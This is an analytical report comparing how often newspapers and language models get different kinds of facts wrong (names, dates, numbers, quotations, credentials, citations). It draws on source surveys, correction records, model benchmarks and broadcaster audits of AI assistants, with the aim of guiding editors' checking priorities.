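Accounting for severity barely changes the US order. It only breaks the tie in frequency between dates and times and moves job titles above misspellings. The most common US error is 15 times as frequent as the least common, while the highest severity score is only 1.7 times the lowest. In Switzerland, accounting for severity moves misspellings from third to sixth, behind wrong names, which Swiss sources considered the most serious factual error.

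These products are rough, since an error rated 4 does not necessarily do twice the harm of one rated 2. But subtracting 1 from every score, so that the most minor errors count as harmless, leaves the first eight places in the US order unchanged.

Accurate claims can also mislead. US sources said that numbers were misleading in 12.7% of stories, almost as often as they said numbers were wrong. They said quotations were distorted or out of context in 21.3%. Their most common complaint, at 27.9%, was that essential information was missing. Comparing each number and quotation with its source would not reliably find these problems, which is presumably why Borel also asks checkers whether the facts add up to a reasonable truth.

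### How the editors' lists compare

Editors and sources agree that numbers and job titles deserve attention, but they differ most over quotations. Misquotation has the highest product in both countries, yet quotations appear in neither Ward's nine categories nor the 13 priorities in Elba's guide, although Elba lists them among common errors. Both may omit quotations because checking them takes too much effort and catches too few errors. An editor without the recording has no good way to check a quotation, however likely it is to be wrong.

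By contrast, both Ward and Harrison Smith put names first, even though wrong names account for a small part of the US total. Ward's reasons are that misspelled names quickly ruin a publication's credibility and are often easy to check. Based on the US figures, and assuming both kinds of check work equally well, names should come before quotations if checking all the names in a story takes less than about a sixth of the effort of checking all its quotations. That seems plausible when the names are in a staff directory and checking the quotations means listening to an hour of audio.

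Elba's guide puts statements that could be libellous first, but the surveys can't show whether that is right. They have no category for libel, and an average severity of about 3 obscures rare disasters. One ruinous accusation among a thousand wrong job titles would barely change the average, but it could do more harm than all the other errors combined. The severity ratings also came from sources, while an error may harm someone else in the story or a reader who acts on it.

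### Who decides what counts as an error

The survey figures assume that the sources are right. In *Newspaper Errors* (1982), William Tillinghast sent stories from two San Jose newspapers to their main sources, who complained of 246 errors in 270 stories. He then showed the complaints to the 47 reporters concerned. Leaving out headlines, which reporters normally don't write, the reporters disputed 78% of the 200 remaining complaints.

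They accepted 46% of complaints about factual errors but only 5% of complaints about subjective ones. Tillinghast placed misquotations in the subjective group after finding that most of the individual complaints were matters of judgement. If those acceptance rates applied to the later US survey, the product for numbers in the table above would fall from 36 to about 17, and the product for misquotations from 63 to about 3. Misquotation would drop from first place to roughly level with dates.

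That calculation is probably too harsh on the sources. The 5% covers omissions and distorted emphasis as well as misquotations, and reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of complaints, compared with 14% among younger colleagues, and the younger reporters' sources were probably not wrong that much more often. The frequency of misquotation presumably lies between the two accounts, so its rank is uncertain.

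A companion paper, *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982), lists individual complaints with the reporters' responses. Reporters readily admitted misspelling Jimenez as "Jiminez" and reporting a $2.5 million loss as $250,000. They tended to concede errors when the information was about the source or had come from the source.

Reporters resisted corrections when a number had changed after they obtained it. One source corrected a 318-vote victory to 480 votes, but the reporter maintained that the published figure had been right at the time. Such disputes are easier to settle if the claim includes the date of the count. Sources also disputed paraphrases. A young entrepreneur complained about a story that gave $30 a day as the average a gold-hunter could find, saying he had called it the minimum. The reporter checked the notes and found that he had said "average"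 quite a few times.

Sources can also immediately recognise a mistake in their own name, title or words, but may not know whether the story gives the right population for the county. The surveys are therefore likely to miss more errors in background facts than in quotations, which could make misquotation rank higher in the table than it should.

An independent check would avoid some of these problems. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2009 study of Irish newspapers in which only 3.4% of 134 sources rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. When the researchers checked 54 items themselves, they found errors in 29. The sample is small, but it suggests that oversensitive sources are not the only reason the surveys find errors in about half of all stories.

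### From stories to claims

The percentages in the table are based on counts of stories, so a story with three wrong names counts once. They are also not adjusted for how many names, numbers and quotations the stories contain. They would therefore not be error rates for claim types even if every complaint were justified.

Suppose, using invented counts, that 100 US stories contain 600 quotations, 1,200 numbers and 20 ages, and that each affected story has one error of a given type. The survey's percentages would then imply that 3.5% of quotations, 1.1% of numbers and 7% of ages are wrong. Ages, which are last in the table, would have the highest error rate of the three. Any realistic counts would change the table's order somewhat, because some types of claim are much more common than others.

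The survey's products therefore show where errors accumulate across a newspaper, but not the error rate per claim, which an editor needs to choose what to check next.

### Why corrections are a poor sample

Newspapers correct very few of their mistakes, which limits the use of published corrections as a way around the disagreements, even though the newspaper itself admits the error. In a study reported by Slate, Maier used questionnaires about stories from ten US dailies. Sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, or less than 2%.

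Errors go uncorrected partly because people don't complain. WNYC Studios reported that of 262 sources who told Maier about mistakes in the *News & Observer*, just 1% had contacted the paper. Complaining often achieves little. In the ten-newspaper study, 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, but only four corrections resulted. Maier has since said that 97% of reported errors go uncorrected.

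The number of corrections also depends on how hard a newspaper looks for errors. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's writer attributes the increase to the paper inviting readers to report errors by email and telephone, and doubts that its journalism had become nine times worse. Corrections probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove and admit, such as misspelled names, relative to misleading emphasis, which can be argued over indefinitely.

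### Nikkei's corrections and model errors

Despite those limits, corrections can show what kinds of mistake get past professional editors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) classified 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023. They found 121 word errors, 79 number errors, 30 errors involving a whole phrase and 4 grammatical errors. They later classified another 122 corrections, from January 2024 to July 2026, and the proportions were similar.

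They also tested whether GPT-5.4 could find errors by reading an article, without searching the web or seeing any source documents. For most of these tests, they planted errors in correct articles by swapping a word or number. The scores are F1, which combines recall with precision (the fraction of flagged words that are wrong) and is low if either is low. The last column gives the scores by category for planted errors in Japanese Wikinews articles.

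| Category | Corrections, 2020–2023 | Corrections, 2024–July 2026 | GPT-5.4's F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 57 | 33 | 43.7% |
| Wrong characters with the same sound | 23 | 9 | 40.8% |
| Similar word | 18 | 7 | not tested |
| Opposite word | 14 | 9 | 41.2% |
| Other word | 9 | 3 | not tested |
| Number with the same number of digits | 29 | 20 | 37.3% |
| Date | 24 | 10 | 34.0% |
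| Number with extra or missing digits | 15 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Unit or period | 11 | 6 | 57.1% |
| Grammar | 4 | 3 | not tested |
| Whole phrase | 30 | 13 | not tested |

The second category comes from the way people type Japanese. A writer enters the sound of a word and software offers matching characters, so a manager named Honda can end up with the characters for a different surname also pronounced Honda. Extra or missing digits turned 20,000 tons into two tons, and a unit error turned a price per gallon into a price per barrel.

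These three kinds of slip (wrong characters, wrong number of digits and wrong unit) made up 49 of the first 234 corrections, or 21%. Iwamoto and colleagues then looked for them in 620 wrong answers from two collections of model errors and found one case. The models tended to replace a name with another of the same kind, such as one Japanese prime minister with another, or a number with another of the same length.

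The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it sets newspaper articles against short answers to questions, and researchers deliberately induced 375 of the 620 errors. A model that rewrites a company report could well confuse millions and billions. Still, the comparison is a reason to test an editor's checklist before adopting it for model text, since some items may guard against typing errors that models rarely make.

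Reading for plausibility, as Ward recommends, may miss many errors in model text. GPT-5.4 was best at finding digit and unit errors, probably because they produce absurd results. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a record human body weight of 635 grams, which anyone would question without knowing the real figure. The model did much worse with wrong names, dates and numbers of the same length, and two of those three are the substitutions that models seemed to favour. Both people and models need to check a source to catch plausible errors.

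Across all categories, GPT-5.4 scored 52.0% on errors planted in Nikkei articles. When it flagged a word, it was right 78.7% of the time, but it found only 38.8% of the errors. It scored 43.8% when asked to pick out whole sentences containing errors. Training on tens of thousands of planted errors and unaltered articles raised the word-level scores of two much smaller models from below 15% to 36.2% and 30.8%.

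Real errors were far harder for GPT-5.4, whose score fell to 16.9% for words and 10.6% for sentences. Iwamoto and colleagues selected 147 of the 234 original corrections for this test, leaving out those in charts and tables and those that a simple word replacement couldn't fix. They suggest that real errors depend more on background knowledge that the article doesn't spell out. Another likely reason is that Nikkei's editors had already caught the obvious mistakes, leaving only those that looked right to a professional. A newer model might do better, but it couldn't establish which Honda runs a department from the article alone.

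### Whether checking reduces errors

The procedures are plausible, but the surveys provide little evidence of how much they help. Neither Tillinghast nor Porlezza and colleagues compared fully checked stories with similar ones that weren't. The closest evidence is a comparison between countries, in which sources reported factual errors in 48% of US newspaper stories and 60% of Swiss ones. US newspapers traditionally had at least two full-time editors go over each story, while European reporters tended to review one another's work.

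Porlezza and colleagues mention editing as one possible explanation and say it needs further study. They also suggest that Swiss sources may have been less willing to overlook small mistakes. The severity ratings fit that explanation, since Swiss sources rated factual errors 2.5 on average and US sources rated them 2.8.

More time does not obviously help either. In Tillinghast's study, reporters on the afternoon paper had to write 86% of their stories in under an hour each, compared with 16% on the morning paper. Yet the errors that sources reported varied little with deadline pressure. The afternoon paper also covered less local government and more specialist news, which may have hidden an effect of deadlines.

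Some newspapers have used their own error counts to decide where to look for mistakes. Margaret Holt told WNYC Studios that about two thirds of the errors in her paper's obituaries one year involved the time or date of the memorial service or the names of the deceased and the survivors. Each section of the paper then began to get a quarterly error report. An editor with a finding that specific has good reason to check three or four details in every obituary, whatever the national surveys show about names and dates.

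Stray proposes that newsrooms also check a random sample of published stories. He estimates that a newsroom checking 60 of its 1,000 monthly stories would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, although the standard formula gives about 12 when half the stories contain errors. A sample of that size is enough to notice a large change over a year.

A direct test of the magazine procedure would randomly assign stories to a full check or to ordinary editing, then have independent checkers examine both groups. Detecting a drop in the share of stories with errors from 50% to 40% would take about 390 stories in each group. If the checkers kept their marked-up copies, they could also count every name, number and quotation they examined and calculate the error rate for each claim type.

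## Model error rates by claim type in controlled tests

The newspaper surveys could not give an error rate per claim, because nobody counted the names, numbers and quotations that were right. Researchers who test language models can avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know.

### Four types of fact in FactNet

The clearest comparison of types is in *FactNet*, a dataset that links statements in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, to passages in Wikipedia articles. Its creators sampled 2,000 facts, 500 each of four types, and turned each one into a question such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" The models answered from memory, with no documents to consult. An answer counted as correct if it matched Wikidata after allowing for date formats, units and alternative names. These are GPT-4o's results on English facts:

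| Type of fact | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, such as dates | 63.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Relational, such as family ties | 65.8% | 31.7% | 2.5% |
| Quantity, such as heights | 80.9% | 16.5% | 2.6% |
| Geographic, such as birthplaces | 84.8% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| All four types | 74.9% | 22.4% | 2.5% |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has replaced it several times since. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, and the ranking of claim types by error rate may have changed.

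The order is also uncertain. The 2.5-point gap between temporal and relational facts could be due to chance, which could produce a gap of about 6 points even if every row used all 500 questions. The 3.7-point gap between quantities and places could also be due to chance. The figures do support dividing the claim types into two groups, since GPT-4o got about a third of dates and relationships wrong but only about a seventh of quantities and places.

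In a text with equal numbers of the four types of claim, an editor who checked only the dates and relationships would cover half the claims and 69% of the errors. But the worst type has less than three times the error rate of the best, so if a date took three times as long to check as a place, and errors in either did equal harm, the editor should start with the places.

The claim types also differ in subject matter. Elsewhere in the paper, the temporal group consists of dates of birth and death and the start and end dates of things like terms of office. The relational group consists of parents, spouses and children, and the quantities are elevations, areas and heights. GPT-4o may have done worse on relationships because the families of minor public figures are obscure, rather than because names are hard. None of the four groups covers quotations, citations, credentials or causes.

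Among the wrong answers, 34% confused one entity with another that was related or had a similar name. Another 28% substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24% gave a wrong value in the right units. The remaining 14% had no obvious source. A substituted date may well appear in the person's biography, so a checking program has to confirm what happened on that date, not only that the date is on the page.

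### Degrees, awards and software packages

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing credentials. It uses about 150,000 responses from 14 models to 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, including writing biographies, summarising news and finding scientific references. For each task, a program splits the response into small units and checks each one against a source such as an index of software packages or a database of papers. GPT-4 performed best of the 14 models.

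GPT-4's error rate was 3% for summaries, 4% for software packages, 13% for biographies and 86% for a set of yes-or-no questions. These rates come from different tasks. Some of the yes-or-no questions asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer to these was always "No", so a model inclined to say yes would have been wrong every time. Ravichander and colleagues also combine the senator questions with others about prime numbers and flight routes in a single score. An editor therefore can't use the 86% to estimate how often a model gets a degree wrong in an ordinary biography.

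The study is more informative about where such errors come from. Ravichander and colleagues took 500 false statements about senators' education and searched large collections of training text for each senator. They sorted errors by three causes:

- **Type A:** the training data contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the false statement, or a true one that became false out of context.
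- **Type C:** the training data contained neither, and the model over-generalised.

For the Llama models, the senators' real education often appeared in C4, a public collection of web text that stood in for Meta's undisclosed training data, so most of these errors were type A. By contrast, 38% to 72% of the nonexistent software packages, depending on the model, appeared in the training text, for example as the name of a file in someone's own project. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the training data contained little to suggest a meeting.

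The right check depends on the cause of the error. A search should catch most type A errors, since the correct fact is available. It may fail on type B because it can return the same false statement that caused the error. For type C, a search may find nothing that supports or contradicts the claim, and *HALoGEN* suggests that models should express uncertainty in such cases.

Newer models have also barely improved at naming real software packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named. The best model in a comparable 2024 test invented 3.59%.

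*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a small test of claims about academic credentials. Monperrus asked 33 models for a biography of himself and marked the errors, so the answer key is unusually reliable. Five models gave the wrong year for his doctorate, four the wrong topic and two the wrong university. Three credited him with a European Research Council award he never won. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors, while Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine.

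These are error counts, not rates, because Monperrus did not count the correct claims. The shortest biography, by GPT-5 nano, had no errors, and the longest, by gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had at least ten. A shorter biography has fewer chances for error because it can leave out details such as the year of a doctorate. A sample of one academic is also too small to show whether credentials are riskier than other claims.

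### Counts of errors in longer answers

Other researchers have labelled the errors in longer answers by type. Most of them did not count the correct claims of each type, so their results give each type's share of all errors, not its error rate.

FAVA, an influential early scheme published by Mishra and colleagues in 2024, classifies errors by type. Wrong entities made up 42.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 55.7% of those by the larger of two Llama 2 models. Invented things accounted for 14.2% and 9.5%, respectively, unverifiable statements for 9.6% and 6.3%, and wrong relations for 4.7% and 2.8%. Most of the rest were whole sentences that the evidence contradicted. The models are long obsolete, and the scheme left out errors in numerical reasoning. The annotators also found the types hard to apply, with 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type.

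*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used the same error types in a study of 30 languages. Annotators in five of the languages labelled 5,777 errors, of which only 22% were wrong entities. But GPT-4 had inserted these errors after being told to include every type, so the mix mainly reflects its instructions. The researchers also trained a program to detect errors, but decided that it identified error types too poorly for them to estimate a rate for each.

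More recently, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, marked the exact words that were wrong in 4,000 answers by a small Arabic model, Fanar-1-9B. They found 2,419 errors in 1,789 answers:

| Broad type | Share of errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 58.9% | wrong date, number, place or job title |
| Context inconsistency | 27.4% | unsupported detail, statement credited to the wrong source |
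| Fabrication | 11.1% | invented person, event or source |
| Irrelevant or unintelligible response | 1.5% | answer to a different question |
| Logical inconsistency | 1.1% | conclusion that doesn't follow |

The scheme also has 22 finer types, including dates, numbers, roles and citations. Counts for these would be far more useful for tiering, but Bekhouche and colleagues publish shares only for the five broad types.

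The share of each error type depended strongly on the subject. Contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science answers. In answers about Islam, 60.9% of the errors were context inconsistencies, a type that includes citing the wrong verse. The same model wrote all the answers, so a checklist based on its science errors would leave an editor poorly prepared to check its answers about Islam.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) lists 59 errors that experts confirmed, of which 42.4% were wrong numeric thresholds and 10.2% were fabricated attributions. Cardiology guidelines contain many thresholds, so thresholds could account for a large share of the errors even if the error rate per threshold were fairly low. The study describes fabricated attribution as the rarest category but clinically the most dangerous, so ranking by error share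 alone would wrongly put it last.

### Answer types in SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the best-known test of short factual answers, which has 4,326 questions. The answer is a date for 32.8% of them, a person for 24.1%, a number for 15.3%, a place for 9.9% and something else for 18.0%. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong.

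Dates make up a third of a deliberately difficult test, but that doesn't show they are the hardest type, because the question writers may have found date questions easy to produce. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the test had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates like these, balanced the answer types and kept 1,000 questions. Neither paper reports accuracy by answer type, although both classify the answers.

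Haas and colleagues also show how much grading rules can affect scores. The original test required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. The new one accepts a range for many of them, such as 8,199 to 8,365 when the true figure is 8,282. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4. Only about a fifth of the questions ask for numbers, so its score on those must have risen by roughly ten points. A ten-point difference between scores on numbers and dates could therefore come from the grading rules.

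Search makes a far bigger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models from 2024 and 2025, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without tools, while performance with tools was nearly perfect. If a model can look up a fact on the web, it may not matter much which types of claim it often gets wrong without searching.

Some other tests compare answer types, with mixed results. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, found that models had more trouble than people with numerical answers. Many of those questions required counting, such as how many US states have a coastline, which means recalling all 50 states and checking each one. GPT-4o's quantity questions in FactNet required recalling only one measurement. Grouping both kinds of question under "number" would combine two different risks.

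*Oolong* (2025) tests models on questions that require combining information from across a long text they are given. Models generally scored lower when the answer was a date, so dates can evidently be difficult even when the model doesn't have to remember them. The difficulty depends a lot on the model, since the gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano was more than four times as wide for dates as for category labels.

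### Why a model might get some types wrong more often

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason to expect errors on certain facts. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, while the answer to a sum is not. Here is the reasoning, with birthdays as the example:

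1. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of those birthdays appear only once. A standard statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, implies that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be new.
2. A calibrated model produces statements about as often as they occur in that kind of text. About 20% of the birthdays it generates will therefore be ones it never saw in training.
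3. The model can't tell which unseen birthdays are true, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one.
4. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false.

Under some regularity conditions, the result holds with at least 99% probability:

> error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, so the last term is tiny for a modern model. The third term is also tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The floor applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training can reduce the error rate below this floor by making the model less calibrated, for instance by teaching it to decline some questions.

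Kalai and Vempala predict different error rates for different types of fact. If half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of such claims wrong. Arithmetic should produce no errors of this kind, and neither should references to published articles, because even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV and in several indexes. Assistants do invent citations, however, so facts that appear only once can't account for all errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title.

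In a follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why later training hasn't removed these errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Tests also reward specific answers, which makes "September 30" a better guess than "sometime in autumn". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure.

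A model's tendency to guess can affect its error rate more than its knowledge does. In SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were each right on about 54% of the questions they attempted. Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions, so it answered 16% of the full set incorrectly, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6% and answered 44% incorrectly.

### Type or rarity

The minimum error rate depends on how often facts appear in training text, not on whether they are dates or names. By this argument, claim type predicts errors only if some types contain more rare facts than others.

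Error rates can also differ between claim types because some answers are easier to guess. Let *u* be the fraction of facts the model doesn't know and *g* the chance that a guess is right. If the model always answers, its error rate is about *u* × (1 − *g*). Suppose it doesn't know 30% of birthdays and 30% of countries of birth. Guessed birthdays are almost never right, so about 30% of its birthdays will be wrong. If it can correctly infer the country from the person's name half the time, only 15% of its countries will be wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-4o did better on places than on dates in FactNet, although the two sets of facts may also differ in rarity.

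Studies that vary the subject's popularity mostly support rarity as a predictor of error. The largest effect was in FActScore, where ChatGPT was less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models did better on Dutch word puzzles when the answer was common (a correlation of 0.45), while most other characteristics of the puzzles made little difference. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that accuracy was generally lower on more recent topics, which have had less time to accumulate mentions. However, GPT-5's errors on river lengths were only loosely related to popularity, and Llama 4 Scout's precision hardly varied with it.

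*FactNet* draws its facts from three tiers of languages, ranked by how much material they have, which gives a rough measure of rarity. GPT-4o got 22.4% of the answers wrong in the top tier, 35.7% in the middle and 44.1% in the bottom. The error rate for Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, rose from 27.8% in the top tier to 48.3% in the bottom. For GPT-4o, the difference between the top and bottom tiers is 22 points, almost the same as the 21 points between dates and places. The paper doesn't break down the answers by claim type within each tier, so the effects of rarity and claim type can't be separated.

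Two findings suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation. The Llama models got the senators' education wrong even though it was easy to find in training text. *PhantomBench* (2026) holds rarity constant by testing models on terms and entities that don't exist, so the training text contains no facts about any of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers to 13.8% of the questions about what something means and 10.0% of those about whether it exists, but only 1.4% of those about its date, probably because it declined to answer date questions more often. Other models gave false answers about dates much more often, one of them to 76.7% of the questions.

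There is no reliable way to convert a fact's rarity into an error rate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate should roughly equal the share of facts missing from its training data. But *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit this relationship to real models and found that the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data.

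A better test would be to ask models for the birth date, birthplace, employer and degree of the same people, at several levels of fame. If dates were wrong more often than birthplaces among equally obscure people, claim type would help predict errors beyond what rarity already predicts. FactNet, SimpleQA and HALoGEN don't make this comparison.

### From short answers to written text

In ordinary writing, unlike in these question tests, the model chooses which claims to make. FactNet requires a birth date whether or not the model knows one. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it doesn't know, which would make the dates it does include more reliable than the test suggests. They could also be less reliable, because a biography that opens without a birth date looks incomplete, and the model may guess. Wei and colleagues say it remains an open question whether accuracy on short answers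 carries over to long responses full of facts.

The phrasing of a question also affects error rates. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, models made the fewest errors on plain knowledge questions, which involve no complex reasoning or false premises. A user who wrongly calls Marta Ellingsen a Nobel laureate when asking for her profile may therefore get more false credentials than one who gives only her name.

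Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. In HalluTruthQA-4K, 20.2% of answers with five words or fewer contained an error, compared with 59.3% of those with 16 to 30 words. Some of that increase must come from longer answers making more claims, but the study doesn't calculate errors per claim. A model that scores well on one-line questions may therefore still produce an error in most of its paragraphs.

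The claim types most prone to error may change when the model has documents to work from. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 errors in summaries, mostly by the stronger models. In 83, the model had misrepresented the source text, and in the other 17 it had added outside information. Wrong entities and wrong predicates were common. An editor checking a summary should therefore check who did what against the original, even though the model had the right names to copy.

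## Errors found in deployed assistants and published documents

Most of the controlled tests asked models for isolated facts from memory. Deployed assistants can search the web, write full answers and cite sources, and some of their errors end up in academic papers and court filings. Audits and court records show which of these errors people have caught, but some types are much easier to catch than others.

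### The broadcasters' audit

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, reports how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries in late May and early June 2025. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to 30 questions that every broadcaster asked. A "significant" issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

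The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Sourcing problems ranked first largely because of Gemini, which had serious ones in 72% of its answers. The other three assistants averaged 18%, about the same as their rate of serious accuracy problems. Gemini did not link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, but an answer with no links can still be entirely correct, so a sourcing problem doesn't mean that a claim is false.

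The judges may have been strict. They worked for broadcasters whose articles the assistants were using, and the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to enforce the law on information integrity.

### Quotations in the audit

In the audit, journalists compared direct quotations with the cited sources and checked that the assistant had named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

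Assistants invented some quotations and reworded real ones. Perplexity changed union leader Sharon Graham's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister.

The 12% is a share of answers, not an error rate for quotations. About 126 answers had a serious quotation problem, compared with about 540 that had a serious accuracy problem of any kind, so at least 15% of all answers had a serious error outside a quotation. But an answer usually contains many more ordinary facts than quotations. If each answer with quotations had two of them, each answer had 15 other facts, and each faulty answer had one error of the relevant kind, then 6% of quotations would be wrong, compared with about 1% of other facts. The audit did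 not count the quotations or the other facts, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Wrong numbers, dates and office-holders

These examples come from the audit and from its companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025):

| Type | What the assistant claimed | What was true at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Francis is Pope (ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini) | Leo XIV had succeeded him |
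| Office | Olaf Scholz is Germany's chancellor (ChatGPT) | He had left office |
| Number | NATO has 30 members (Copilot) | It had 32 |
| Number | The UK and Europe have had seven cases of bird flu (ChatGPT) | The UK alone had had seven |
| Number | Putin has been president for 25 years (Perplexity) | He was prime minister for four of them |
| Date | Two astronauts will return to Earth in February 2025 (Copilot, in June 2025) | They were already back |
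| Cause | Tariff escalation caused the April 2025 stock market crash (ChatGPT) | The trigger was the "reciprocal" tariffs announced on 2 April |

Four of the seven claims had gone out of date. Copilot named Francis as Pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. It also cited a 2023 article for the number of NATO members. The article supported that number, so only a check against current information would have caught the error.

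The results by question also suggest that whether a fact changes over time matters more than the type of claim. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Both facts are numbers, but the death toll had kept rising, while the number of host countries had been fixed for years. Some of the issues concerned context or opinion, so these percentages are not error rates for the numbers themselves. The wording of a claim usually shows whether the fact could have changed, so an editor could reasonably put current office-holders, death tolls and membership counts in a higher tier than dates of birth.

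Sources can also disagree about a number. Stanford HAI audited six chatbots and found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for news from elsewhere. It warned that those sources may report different figures. Wrong numbers in consumer advice can cost readers money. The consumer group Which? found that Meta's assistant got the amount of compensation for a delayed flight and the timings wrong.

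### What has changed since the audit

During the audit, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models. The audit does not identify the models behind Copilot and Perplexity.

Assistants were already showing signs of improvement in 2025. The BBC had done a smaller audit of answers from December 2024, and Tech.co reported that 19% of those citing BBC content contained factual errors such as wrong numbers and dates. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-rated answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but chance could explain that difference, since the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the improvement on equivalent products may have been larger.

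The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest substitute is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 test in which staff at the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave old figures and policies as current. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it, much as ChatGPT had extended the UK's bird flu count to Europe.

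### Invented references

The broadcasters' sourcing category mixes missing links, irrelevant links and links that don't exist. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured only references to papers that nobody can find. They asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science and extracted 331,809 references. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% to 94.93% across models.

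A program checked whether each reference was valid by searching for its title in DBLP, an index of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar, then on the wider web. It counted the reference as valid if the closest match was more than 90% similar to the title the model gave. Researchers checked 400 references from each group by hand and agreed with all of the "valid" verdicts and 98% of the "invalid" ones.

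This method catches invented references but few other errors. It misses real titles listed with the wrong authors or year, and real papers unrelated to the sentence citing them.

The instructions also encouraged guessing by requiring exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbidding apologies or an empty list. A model that could name only six suitable papers had to invent the rest or break the rules. Xu and colleagues treat the rates as a baseline for comparing models and don't claim that they apply to ordinary writing.

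Half the requests turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning together. The table shows the percentage of invalid references for seven of the models and the average for all 13:

| Model | Search and reasoning off | Search and reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 75.8% | 68.1% |
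| UI-TARS-1.5 | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 52.7% | 54.8% |

For nine of the 13 models, the setting changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A working search would probably have made more difference, given how well Gemini 2.5 Pro did with tools on SimpleQA Verified. Xu and colleagues reached the models through a third-party service and acknowledge that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about assistants that do look references up.

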